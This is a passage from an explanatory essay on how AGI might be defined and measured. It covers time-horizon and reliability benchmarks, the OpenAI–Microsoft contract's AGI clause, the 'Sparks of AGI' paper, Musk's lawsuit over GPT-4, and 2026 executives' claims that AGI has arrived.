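The last two rows are only rough illustrations. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because doing so would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could change the result. The shape of the curve is also doubtful. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reports that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. If so, GPT-5 would be only slightly more reliable on a 9-minute task than on a 25-minute one, and might reach 90% reliability only on much shorter tasks.

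Newer models have much longer horizons, but they also seem to lose more when the required success rate rises. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports a fall from 12 hours at 50% to 70 minutes at 80%, a drop of about 90%. It attributes these figures to GPT-6 Astra without giving a source. They probably belong to Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, because tdko reports that METR corrected that model's 50% horizon from 14.5 hours to 12.

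Huxiu also describes these figures as how long the model can work independently, which is a common misunderstanding. A 12-hour horizon means the task would take a person 12 hours. METR says models are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete.

At a model's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, its success rate can still vary widely from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew which tasks it always completed could depend on it for those and might reasonably call it reliable, while someone who had to trust it with whatever came up would not.

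People fail some of these tasks too, but METR's averages leave out people's failed attempts. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for those failures raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. Anyone setting a fair reliability threshold would need to state how reliable the people are.

The measurements are also least reliable for the best models. Since May 2026, METR has warned that results above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. In January, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. A threshold of, say, one working week with an 80% success rate would be hard to test.

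### Simple questions, sixteen times

Humanity's First Exam tests reliability on short questions, which take people about a minute. Each of its 136 question families has an original question and three variants that change details, such as names or the layout of a picture, but need the same skill. Kelly and colleagues ran each question six times per model and used these runs to estimate how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of a family's four questions four times.

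| Model | Correct on one try | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The first five rows are the models included in the 86% average mentioned earlier. Claude Opus 5.5 is less than seven points behind GPT-6.2 Astra in the first column but 29 points behind in the second, because a single mistake among a family's 16 answers fails the whole family.

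Across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, which is a gap in ability, and the other half came from questions that it sometimes got right, which is inconsistency. Refusals also count as failures. Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4% if its refusals had counted as correct, so anyone setting a threshold also has to decide whether a system fails when it could answer but its developer's safety rules stop it.

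The exam makes models look worse than they would on ordinary questions. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in an earlier test group got it wrong and at least three out of four people got the original question right. Most of the models in the final results came out later, so the researchers didn't choose questions to defeat those models, but did look for the kinds of mistakes that AI makes.

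It's also unclear whether people would pass the stricter test. They got 90.8% of the original questions right on one try, but they didn't repeat the questions or try the variants. If each answer independently had a 90.8% chance of being right, a person would get all 16 right only 21% of the time (0.908¹⁶). That is probably too pessimistic, since the same calculation predicts 70% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 92.4%. The models' mistakes are concentrated in certain questions, and people's may be too. But a threshold that required perfect consistency could exclude the people it was meant to represent.

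### At what cost and speed?

Users can often make a model more reliable by using more computation. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 63.1% on the 16-answer measure at low reasoning effort and 80.5% at high effort, where it produced over 200 times as much reasoning text. Repeated attempts can also help. If a model has a 50% chance of success on each independent attempt and the user can recognize a correct answer, five attempts will produce at least one about 97% of the time. More attempts won't help with tasks the model always fails.

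Without a limit on cost, a system could qualify by spending huge sums on each answer. But if it must do a job as well as a person for no more than the person's wage, it could become AGI just because its developer cut prices, or qualify in Switzerland but not in Vietnam, where wages are lower. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than people in the ARC-AGI-3 games but cost about ten times as much, so it would pass a threshold based on moves but fail one based on cost.

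Speed is easier to include in a threshold when the work has a deadline. A correct translation is useless to a diplomat if it arrives after the meeting, but a few extra days hardly matter for a mathematical proof.

### With or without a body?

According to a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, which Siegler links to in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026), an AI that can't dribble a basketball "with smarts" doesn't have general intelligence. This is a good example because dribbling past an opponent takes strength and coordination, but also the judgment to predict what the opponent will do.

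Leaving this kind of intelligence out of the definition of AGI may be sensible if the purpose is to predict what will happen to office jobs, but this excludes it because it matters little for that purpose, not because it lacks generality. Requiring a body creates the opposite problem, since a system could fail because of a weak motor that its developer could replace in an afternoon.

### The model alone, or with its tools?

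GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness. METR saw smaller differences when it moved its tests to new software. On the same tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimated time horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, while the estimate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78. The margins of error are wide, but METR found that o3's lower success rate was statistically significant.

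Humanity's First Exam bans tools for both models and people. The models couldn't search or run code, and the people couldn't use a calculator or a character counter. Under these rules, three out of four people made a mistake when listing the capital letters in a sentence, which anyone with a computer could avoid with a simple program. Banning tools shows what a model can do unaided, but a threshold meant to predict what AI will do at work should probably allow the tools that workers have.

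Even if each of these seven choices had only two reasonable answers, there would be 128 possible thresholds (2⁷).

### The contract that depended on AGI

OpenAI and Microsoft needed a threshold because their contract gave AGI legal consequences. According to Huxiu, if OpenAI's board declared that the company had achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its rights to later technology. The idea was that AGI would be too important for one company to own. Huxiu says the contract didn't define AGI, and that the 2023 investment round added a financial test, under which Microsoft's exclusive rights would end once a system could generate profits of around $100 billion.

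A profit threshold is easier to verify than "most economically valuable work" because accountants can check it. But profit depends on competition as well as a system's ability. If three companies had equally capable systems, they might undercut one another until none earned $100 billion. A company could also make that much from a narrow product, such as a system that only selects advertisements.

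OpenAI and Microsoft revised their arrangement in October 2025 so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). This addressed a conflict of interest, because OpenAI would benefit from a declaration and Microsoft would lose by it. However, the announcement didn't include the definition of AGI that the panel would use.

In a joint statement on February 27, 2026, the companies said that the "contractual definition of AGI" and the process for applying it remained the same (Willison, 2026). So the contract contained a definition by then, even if it had lacked one at first. On April 27, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement that no longer mentions AGI.

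| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology | Until AGI | Ended |
| Microsoft's license to models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032, but not exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI, or through 2030 if that came first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
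| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total limit |

OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Quartz (2026) reports that the payments are 20% of revenue and that Microsoft no longer has to assess whether OpenAI has achieved AGI to work out what each side owes.

OpenAI said the changes would bring simplicity and certainty, and the dates do, because they don't require an expert panel's judgment. But they no longer serve the original purpose. If OpenAI builds an extraordinarily capable system in 2028, Microsoft will have the same license to it as to an ordinary chatbot. At a press briefing that September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Siegler.

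### A vague word with clear cases

A word is vague if it has borderline cases. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, but if you keep removing grains, you eventually have no heap. The term "AGI" seems vague in the same way, because nobody would expect one more percentage point on a test to turn an ordinary system into AGI.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compares reaching AGI to a long drive to the Bay Area. A driver from Chicago clearly hasn't arrived while crossing Nebraska and clearly has in downtown Oakland, but the passengers could argue about which town in between is the first to count. Even without settling that, they could tell they were getting closer and would agree they had arrived once they reached Oakland. Similarly, a pocket calculator clearly isn't AGI, and a machine that could do everything any person can do would satisfy nearly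 every definition.

The comparison works less well for some of the seven choices. A drive follows one road, while an AI system can be far above the human level in mathematics and still below it in counting mugs. Two people who disagree about whether AGI needs a body have different destinations in mind, so the word is ambiguous as well as vague. More progress will eventually end an argument about vagueness, but better mathematics will never satisfy someone who thinks AGI needs a body.

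Some philosophers, called supervaluationists, handle vagueness by considering every reasonable way of making a word precise. They count a statement as true if it holds on all of them, false if it holds on none, and neither true nor false otherwise. On this view, a system is definitely AGI if it passes every reasonable threshold and definitely not AGI if it passes none. The imaginary remote worker from the section on definitions would be a borderline case if both the strict and the lenient definitions are reasonable.

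This seems a sensible way to use the word, but someone still has to decide which thresholds are reasonable. If they include a test like rediscovering relativity, a system could do everything ordinary adults do and remain a borderline case indefinitely.

Disagreement over whether a system is AGI shows at most that the system isn't a clear case, because people define AGI differently. People who require a body and people who don't could disagree forever about a system without one, however capable it became. Huxiu argues that the disagreement proves AGI hasn't arrived, because people would stop arguing if a system had crossed the line. That would be persuasive if everyone had the same line in mind.

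### Moving goalposts

The AI effect, described earlier, is the habit of no longer counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. People often accuse critics who do this of moving the goalposts. The accusation is fair when a critic raises the threshold, for example from the abilities of an ordinary adult to those of Einstein. But a critic who decides that chess was a poor test has only changed their mind about the evidence.

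Benchmark designers sometimes have a good reason to raise the requirement. Kelly and colleagues describe the reliability that people should expect as a "moving target". They think it will eventually include tasks that are difficult for people, such as hard mathematics, because users will come to treat these as routine. A rising requirement is reasonable for a company deciding what to improve next, but it would be a poor threshold for AGI, since a system could match people at everything and still fail to qualify because expectations had risen.

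The threshold can also become easier to meet as people use the term more loosely. Companies have used "artificial intelligence" for spam filters and shopping-mall voice guides, which is far from what the field's founders meant. Siegler thinks "AGI" is now being stretched in the same way and has become a marketing term. A company that wants attention for a new model has a reason to prefer an easy threshold.

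A partial remedy is to write the threshold down before anyone knows which systems will pass it, as Marcus and Brundage did with their ten tasks. Statisticians do something similar when they compare prices with those of a fixed base year. People could then say that a system meets a threshold set in 2024, even if they think a harder one is now necessary.

### The case for dropping the term

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that the term makes it harder to choose good research goals. They object to making AGI the field's main goal, so someone could agree with them and still use the term. But several of their six objections also apply to the term itself.

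The first objection is that a shared word gives a false impression of agreement. Two laboratories can both say they are building AGI while one plans to automate office work and the other to build a machine that learns like a child. A related objection is that vague claims are hard to refute. If a company doesn't say what would count as failure, nearly any good result can look like progress toward AGI.

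Another objection is that a definition can present a choice about values as a technical matter. OpenAI's charter, for example, puts economic value first, which favors work that people pay for. Critics also describe a "generality debt", which builds up when developers rely on a system being flexible and put off deciding what it is for. A hospital that wants help reading X-rays can test a system on that task, but it has little use for a promise that the system will be good at everything.

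They recommend setting many specific goals and letting a wider range of people choose them. Specific goals would be easier to test, since "read these X-rays as accurately as a radiologist, at this cost" already settles most of the choices that make AGI so hard to define.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists who often criticize exaggerated claims about AI, argue in their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone* that no threshold of ability will produce sudden effects on the economy, because businesses and institutions take a long time to adopt new technology. In their view, a company or government wouldn't learn what to do from an announcement that AGI had arrived. They contrast AGI with nuclear weapons, whose first test was an unmistakable event.

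This is a good argument against treating AGI as a date on which everything changes, but a weaker one against the concept itself. A child doesn't become literate on a single day, and the economy doesn't change when they do, but it is still useful to know whether the child can read. The argument also depends on adoption staying slow, which is less certain if AI systems can do much of the work of adoption themselves.

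### The case for keeping it

The strongest reason to keep the term AGI is that specific goals leave out breadth. A system could read X-rays, write contracts and prove theorems because its developers prepared it for each task, or because it can learn almost anything. The difference matters to a radiologist who loses a job to AI. The radiologist can retrain for work that a narrow AI can't do, but a general enough AI may be able to learn that work too, and faster.

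Some commitments also depend on the idea of AGI, such as OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that gets close to AGI first. Without the term, the promise would have no stated condition. Fixed dates could replace AGI in the contract with Microsoft because that contract was largely about money, but they wouldn't work for the promise, which is meant to apply when a particular kind of system is near, whenever that happens.

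A word can be useful even when people disagree about its meaning. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite "privacy" as a disputed word, and accept the view that the dispute is helpful because it lets the concept adapt as technology changes. Legislators pass privacy laws without first settling what privacy is, by specifying what a company may not do with a customer's address or medical records. A law about AGI could likewise specify which people, which tasks and what success rate it refers to.

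## Did GPT-4 qualify as AGI?

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, qualifies as AGI only under definitions that require a wide range of abilities and allow many of them to be mediocre. It fails definitions that also require autonomy, reliability or the ability to keep learning. Within weeks of its release, Microsoft researchers described it as an early, incomplete AGI, and in 2024 Elon Musk asked a court to rule that it was AGI. A jury rejected his case in 2026 because he had sued too late, so the trial didn't settle whether GPT-4 was AGI.

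### The experiments behind "Sparks of AGI"

Researchers at Microsoft, a close partner of OpenAI, got access to GPT-4 months before the public did. In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues published a 155-page paper about it, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They had tested an early, text-only version that hadn't yet been trained to avoid hate speech and misinformation.

"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" used a definition of intelligence that 52 psychologists endorsed in 1994. It describes intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas, and learning quickly and from experience. The definition lists abilities to test but sets no pass mark for any of them.

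In Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023), a podcast interview, Bubeck said the team had moved away from benchmarks because the existing ones were too easy for GPT-4 and might have been in its training data. BIG-bench, a large set of tests from Google, has a code hidden in its files so that people can tell whether a model has trained on them, and GPT-4 could reproduce the code.

Tests designed for people had a different problem, because GPT-4 lacked some abilities that testers take for granted in people. GPT-4 passed mock interviews for software engineering jobs, and in the one for Amazon it outscored every human user of the practice website. Bubeck thought it would be misleading to conclude that Amazon could hire it. Interviewers assume that a candidate will remember their work from one day to the next, which GPT-4 couldn't do.

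So the team mostly improvised, making odd requests that they thought nobody had written about. One night Bubeck, whose three-year-old daughter loved unicorns, asked GPT-4 to draw one in TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams in mathematical papers. He was fairly sure that no TikZ unicorn existed online. The result was crude, but it had a horn, a tail and legs in the right places.

According to a New York Times report republished by Khaleej Times, the researchers later deleted the code for the horn and asked GPT-4 to fix the program so that it drew a unicorn again. GPT-4 put the horn back. This is better evidence than the first drawing, because GPT-4 had to work out what was missing from this one and couldn't simply copy a unicorn from memory.

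GPT-4 was also asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail so that they wouldn't fall. It suggested arranging the eggs in three rows on the book and laying the laptop on top as a flat base for the bottle and nail. It had evidently learned from text, without physical experience, that eggs are fragile and that several can share a load.

For mathematics, the team asked GPT-4 for a proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, with every line rhyming. GPT-4 didn't have to discover the proof, which is over 2,000 years old and appears in many textbooks, but it had to keep the logic intact while making the lines rhyme, and it did.

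The team also tested reasoning about beliefs. In one story, Alice puts a photo in a shared folder, and Bob moves it to another folder without telling her. GPT-4 correctly predicted that Alice would look where she had left it. The story is based on a well-known test that psychologists give children, which uses a hidden toy. The researchers changed the setting to make it harder for the model to rely on memory.

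### What GPT-4 couldn't do

Bubeck thought planning ahead was one of GPT-4's most serious weaknesses. In his favorite example, the model gets a sum such as 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 = 588 and has to change one digit on the left to reach a specified new total. Changing the first 7 to a 9, for example, gives 594. People solve this by trying a digit, working out the effect and trying another.

GPT-4 guessed a digit because it wrote its answer one word at a time and couldn't experiment first. Once it had written something wrong, the mistake became part of the text it was continuing, so the text that followed tended to justify the mistake instead of correcting it. Reasoning models such as o3 arrived more than a year later.

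GPT-4's abilities were also uneven. Bubeck said it could solve some Olympiad-level math problems and then make an elementary school mistake when adding two numbers. It also couldn't prove anything that mathematicians didn't already know how to prove. Bubeck thought proving a new theorem would be the clearest demonstration of intelligence, and imagined a future GPT-5 proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the prime numbers.

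### What "sparks" meant

"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" is best known for saying that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system. In it, Bubeck and colleagues also wrote that GPT-4 had attained a form of general intelligence and that its performance on tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine, law and psychology was strikingly close to that of humans.

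"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" didn't claim that GPT-4 was a finished AGI or that it was conscious, and Sébastien Bubeck, the paper's lead author, said the model's intelligence was clearly not humanlike. He and Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, weren't sure how to describe what they had seen. They settled on "sparks" because they thought the word would capture other researchers' imagination.

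The words "early (yet still incomplete)" can be read two ways. GPT-4 was already AGI if it only needed improvement, but not if it still lacked something AGI requires. People who later quoted the paper tended to pick the reading that suited their argument.

### Could anyone check the claims?

Gary Marcus responded almost immediately in *Pride goes before destruction, a haughty spirit before a fall*, calling the paper a press release "masquerading as science" and asking whether a calculator could also count as an early yet incomplete AGI. The calculator is a poor comparison because it can only do arithmetic, while GPT-4 could attempt almost any written task. But Marcus was right that the phrase set no threshold, so it is hard to imagine a result that would have disproved the paper's claim.

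His more serious objection was that OpenAI hadn't disclosed the training data. To show that a model can reason about new problems, you have to know the problems are new to it. Strange requests are less likely to be in the training data, but outsiders couldn't search the data to check. Ernest Davis told Marcus that OpenAI had also begun adding users' experiments to the training data, so a question that was new in March might not be new in June.

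Like Bubeck, the critics Narayanan and Kapoor warned that training text could contaminate scores on published tests. GPT-4's knowledge of the BIG-bench code is a clear example. That knowledge supports Bubeck's decision to improvise tests, and it is also a reason to distrust the exam results that made GPT-4 famous.

Outsiders couldn't repeat the paper's experiments because they didn't have the early version of GPT-4, which Microsoft acknowledged was more powerful than the public one. They could still test the broader claim about GPT-4's abilities by putting new questions to the public version, and people did.

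A collection of good answers also doesn't show how often a model gives them. A model that could handle one strange request in five would produce about 40 successes in 200 tries, enough to fill a long paper. Bubeck and colleagues did report failures, and Ece Kamar, another Microsoft researcher, admitted that the model's behavior wasn't always consistent. But most of the examples came without a success rate, so readers couldn't tell whether the unicorn drawing was typical.

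Maarten Sap, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, accused big companies of "co-opting the research paper format into PR pitches". He pointed out that the introduction to "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" called the paper's approach subjective and informal.

Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and stood to gain if people were impressed by GPT-4. But its license covered only technology that fell short of AGI, so if GPT-4 was AGI, Microsoft had no right to it. The contract therefore gave Microsoft a reason to want a different title for its researchers' paper.

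The psychologist Alison Gopnik accepted that such systems were powerful but thought it unclear whether their text came from anything like human reasoning. She noted that everyone tends to see a mind in a complicated machine. Her doubt matters if AGI has to think as people do, but not under a definition based only on what a system can do, like that of Morris and colleagues.

### The argument that AGI had already arrived

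In October 2023, Google vice president Blaise Agüera y Arcas and former Google research director Peter Norvig published *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They made the boldest case for that year's models, arguing that ChatGPT and its main rivals qualified as AGI, not only GPT-4.

They argued that a narrow system does the tasks its designers chose, and that even a system trained on many tasks is limited to what its engineers had in mind. A language model can attempt a task that nobody planned for, as long as someone can describe it. Their example was a made-up word, "equiantonyms", for opposites with the same number of letters, such as "hard" and "soft". A user can define the word in a prompt and ask for more pairs.

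This ability, which researchers call in-context learning, was the most important of the five kinds of generality in the essay. The other four were the range of topics, tasks, languages, and modalities (text, images, sound and so on). Agüera y Arcas and Norvig concluded that the models could competently do "pretty much any information task that can be done by humans", if people could state the task in ordinary language and measure the result.

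In their 2023 essay "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here," Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig admitted that the leading models of the time invented citations and got simple sums wrong. They compared the models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable by later standards but is still recognized as the first general-purpose electronic computer, because users could program it for many kinds of calculation. On this view, later models would improve on those of 2023 as later computers improved on ENIAC, but the 2023 models were already general.

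The comparison is imperfect because ENIAC's main fault was slowness. A patient user would usually get the right answer from it, but waiting doesn't help when a model multiplies two numbers wrongly. A model can use a calculator, which the essay mentions in general terms as calling on other services, but in 2023 there was no such simple remedy for poor planning or for forgetting everything between conversations.

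Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought people were reluctant to accept their conclusion for four reasons: skepticism about the tests, commitment to rival theories of AI, a wish to keep humans special, and worry about the economic consequences. They agreed with much of the first, because a model that passes a bar exam may have been trained for that kind of question. The other three are mainly about critics' motives. Some critics may well have had these motives, but their objections, such as that a model can't multiply, could still be correct.

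### The replies

In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), Marcus and Davis called the essay "an epic act of goal-post shifting". They thought that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had lowered the threshold for AGI, whereas people usually make that accusation against skeptics who raise it. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna made the same complaint in a 2023 podcast episode, *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*.

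Marcus and Davis took their threshold for AGI from criteria that Marcus had drawn up the year before, after consulting Goertzel and Legg. The criteria required reliability, and the models of 2023 couldn't count dependably, multiply five-digit numbers or always follow the rules of chess, even though their training text presumably explained how to do all three. One critic's nine-year-old child was better at the multiplication. When Marcus and Davis asked Legg on X about the essay, he answered diplomatically but, by their account, agreed that it had lowered the standard for AGI.

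They also listed language-only tasks that the models couldn't do competently, such as understanding a full-length book or cross-examining a hostile witness. This is their best argument, because if the essay is claiming that a model can do nearly any task in words, a few important counterexamples seriously weaken that claim.

A defender of the essay could reply that many adults can't cross-examine a witness either. That would be fair for cross-examination but not for most of the list, which also includes answering questions and summarizing.

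Two of the other arguments are less convincing. Marcus and Davis pointed out that the World Wide Web, which physicists developed for sharing papers, turned out to be useful for much else and still isn't AGI. But people use the Web to do things, whereas GPT-4 wrote the poem or the program itself. Marcus and Davis also argued that if language models were AGI, everyone would use them for everything, while engineers in fields such as robotics often preferred other methods. But general intelligence doesn't have to be the best tool for every task, since people have it and still use calculators.

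Agüera y Arcas hasn't given up his earlier position. In an introduction to an interview with him, the Poggio Lab at MIT summarizes his more recent view: LLMs don't imitate intelligence but are "the real thing". That can be true of GPT-4 without making it AGI, because an intelligent system can still have a narrower range of abilities than a person.

### Musk's lawsuit

On February 29, 2024, Musk sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman in a California state court. Musk had helped found OpenAI in 2015 and given it more than $44 million by his own count. He alleged that he, Altman and Brockman had made a "Founding Agreement" under which OpenAI would be a nonprofit, develop AGI for the benefit of humanity, and share its technology openly unless safety required otherwise.

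The label mattered because OpenAI had said, according to Fortune (2024), that its 2020 license with Microsoft would expire once OpenAI achieved AGI. Musk's *Complaint* (2024) argued that Microsoft had no right to GPT-4 because GPT-4 was AGI and Microsoft had rights only to "pre-AGI" technology. He asked the court to rule that GPT-4 was AGI, and also to rule on Q*, a secret OpenAI project that he believed had an even stronger claim to being AGI.

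But under the arrangement, OpenAI's board decided when the company had reached AGI, and the board hadn't said it had. Musk argued that nobody could trust the board to decide. It had fired Altman in November 2023, and most of its members left when he returned days later. Musk alleged that Altman had picked the replacements with Microsoft's approval, that they knew too little about AI, and that they had every reason to keep putting off a declaration of AGI.

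The evidence that GPT-4 was AGI was weak. Musk cited its exam scores, including the 90th percentile on the bar exam, the 99th on a verbal test for graduate school applicants, and 77% on an exam for sommeliers. He concluded that it reasoned better than the average human. The Decoder objected that GPT-4 reasoned poorly on other benchmarks, such as GAIA. Even Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who thought AGI had arrived, had warned against reading too much into exam results.

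His other main evidence was the "sparks" paper, which he presented as an admission by Microsoft's own scientists. His lawyers quoted the words "yet still incomplete" but treated GPT-4 as an early version of AGI that already qualified. They made the central allegation "on information and belief", which in law means that a party believes something but doesn't know it firsthand.

Musk's complaint contained two definitions of AGI. The background section defined it as a machine with intelligence "for a wide variety of tasks like a human", which GPT-4 arguably met. In connection with the license, Musk quoted OpenAI's website, which used the charter's definition of AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. He alleged only that GPT-4 was better than humans at "a wide variety" of such tasks, which can be far fewer than most, and he offered no evidence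 that it was highly autonomous.

OpenAI's main answer was that the Founding Agreement was "a fiction" (Hetzner, 2024, *Sam Altman's OpenAI comes out swinging against 'incoherent' and 'frivolous' Elon Musk*). Its lawyers said that Musk had supported a for-profit structure as long as he controlled it, and now wanted OpenAI's success for himself. If there was no agreement, OpenAI couldn't have broken it, even if GPT-4 was AGI. This was a sensible strategy because it let OpenAI fight the case without asking a judge to define AGI.

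Musk took the dispute to federal court, filing a new suit on August 5, 2024, according to the Daily Journal. By the trial in Oakland in spring 2026, the case had become about money and charity. The jury considered whether OpenAI and its co-founders had breached a charitable trust and whether they had unjustly enriched themselves, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

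On May 18, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to reject both claims, finding that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing (Fortune, 2026). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day and said substantial evidence supported it (Michigan Public, 2026).

The verdict form, published by The Decoder (2026), shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing. They didn't decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or whether GPT-4 was AGI. Musk called the outcome "a calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

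A successful appeal might revive his claims about the charity, but a ruling on GPT-4 would now have little practical effect on Microsoft, because OpenAI and Microsoft had replaced the AGI condition in their contract with fixed dates that April.

### GPT-4 under each definition

The table applies the main definitions of AGI to GPT-4 as it was in 2023. Where a definition is loosely worded, the verdict depends on a judgment about its most natural meaning.

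| Definition | Does GPT-4 qualify? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's | Yes | It could attempt almost any task that a user described in words, and they treat its errors as flaws in an existing AGI |
| The "basic concept" in Musk's complaint | Arguably | "A wide variety of tasks" sets no standard for how well |
| The "sparks" paper's | Partly | "Early" suggests yes and "incomplete" suggests no |
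| Levels of AGI | Only as "Emerging AGI" | That is one level below the one that best fits most definitions of AGI |
| OpenAI's charter | No | It relied on a person to direct it, and it couldn't outperform people at most paid work |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities | No | It scored 27%, with zeros for long-term memory storage and for on-the-spot reasoning |
| ARC Prize's | No | It couldn't learn new skills nearly as efficiently as people |
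| Legg's minimal AGI | No | It couldn't do some things that most people typically do, such as remember yesterday's conversation |
| Hassabis's usage | No | It had large weak spots and hadn't shown that it could invent |
| Amodei's "powerful AI" | No | It was far below a Nobel Prize winner and couldn't manage tasks lasting weeks |
| Universal intelligence | No yes-or-no answer | The scale has no AGI threshold |

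Although GPT-4 did very well on professional exams, it fell far short of the charter's standard of outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. More than two years after GPT-4's release, the best system tested on the Remote Labor Index completed only 2.5% of the projects. The index may be unusually hard for language models, but not by enough to change this conclusion.

The definitions that GPT-4 meets, fully or in part, depend mostly on breadth. Morris and colleagues' Level 1, for example, requires a system only to match or somewhat exceed an unskilled person. GPT-4 could write a sonnet, explain a contract and fix a computer program, and no earlier AI system could do so many different things so well. Someone who had learned the term AGI in 2007, when it mostly distinguished general systems from specialized ones such as chess programs, could reasonably have thought GPT-4 was what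 researchers had been looking for.

Definitions of AGI that exclude GPT-4 do so largely because of abilities that few exams test. GPT-4 knew more law than almost anyone who isn't a lawyer, but employers take for granted that an ordinary office worker can remember a correction from last week, notice a mistake before sending a report, and keep working without a new instruction every few minutes.

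## Do the models of 2026 qualify as AGI?

The best models of 2026 qualify as AGI under definitions that require broad abilities and roughly human performance on intellectual tasks. Nobody has shown that they meet definitions that require outperforming people at most paid work, or learning on the job as people do. In September 2026, OpenAI's president said he thought AGI had arrived, and Nvidia's chief executive said it had. Both were praising GPT-6 Astra, but neither named a test it had passed.

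### What Brockman, Altman and Huang said

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026). He guessed that in a couple of years people would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

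Brockman was giving a personal opinion, not making a declaration for OpenAI. When someone asked whether the company was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract. In the same answer, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", Siegler reports. He also left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026). OpenAI's official account listed benchmark results and didn't use the term AGI.

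Brockman was less definite in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said the model to cross most people's threshold for AGI might be the one before Astra, Astra itself or the one after. He had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognize, but *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by the launch he thought AGI had come in bits and pieces.

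Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently dismissed the term "AGI" on a podcast as "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age. Before that, he had told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", as quoted in techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* (2026). A few days after that remark, he told Forbes that he had meant it as a spiritual statement and that AGI would still take many medium-sized breakthroughs.

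Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X on September 6 that "AGI has arrived". He was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that Nvidia had sold the chips that trained Astra and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI that February. Huang therefore had an interest in the claim, though that doesn't make it false. But he had already said in March, on Lex Fridman's podcast, that AGI was here (Fortune, 2026), so if he was right then, Astra can't have brought it about.

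Gary Marcus answered within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Marcus was right, and a benchmark score would not have made up for their absence. If a perfect score on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games proved that AGI had arrived, it would have arrived in August, a month before Astra, when Nvidia reported such a score. Franzen (2026) recounts in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that Nvidia used Claude Opus 5 in an elaborate harness, and that the model scored only about 30% without one.

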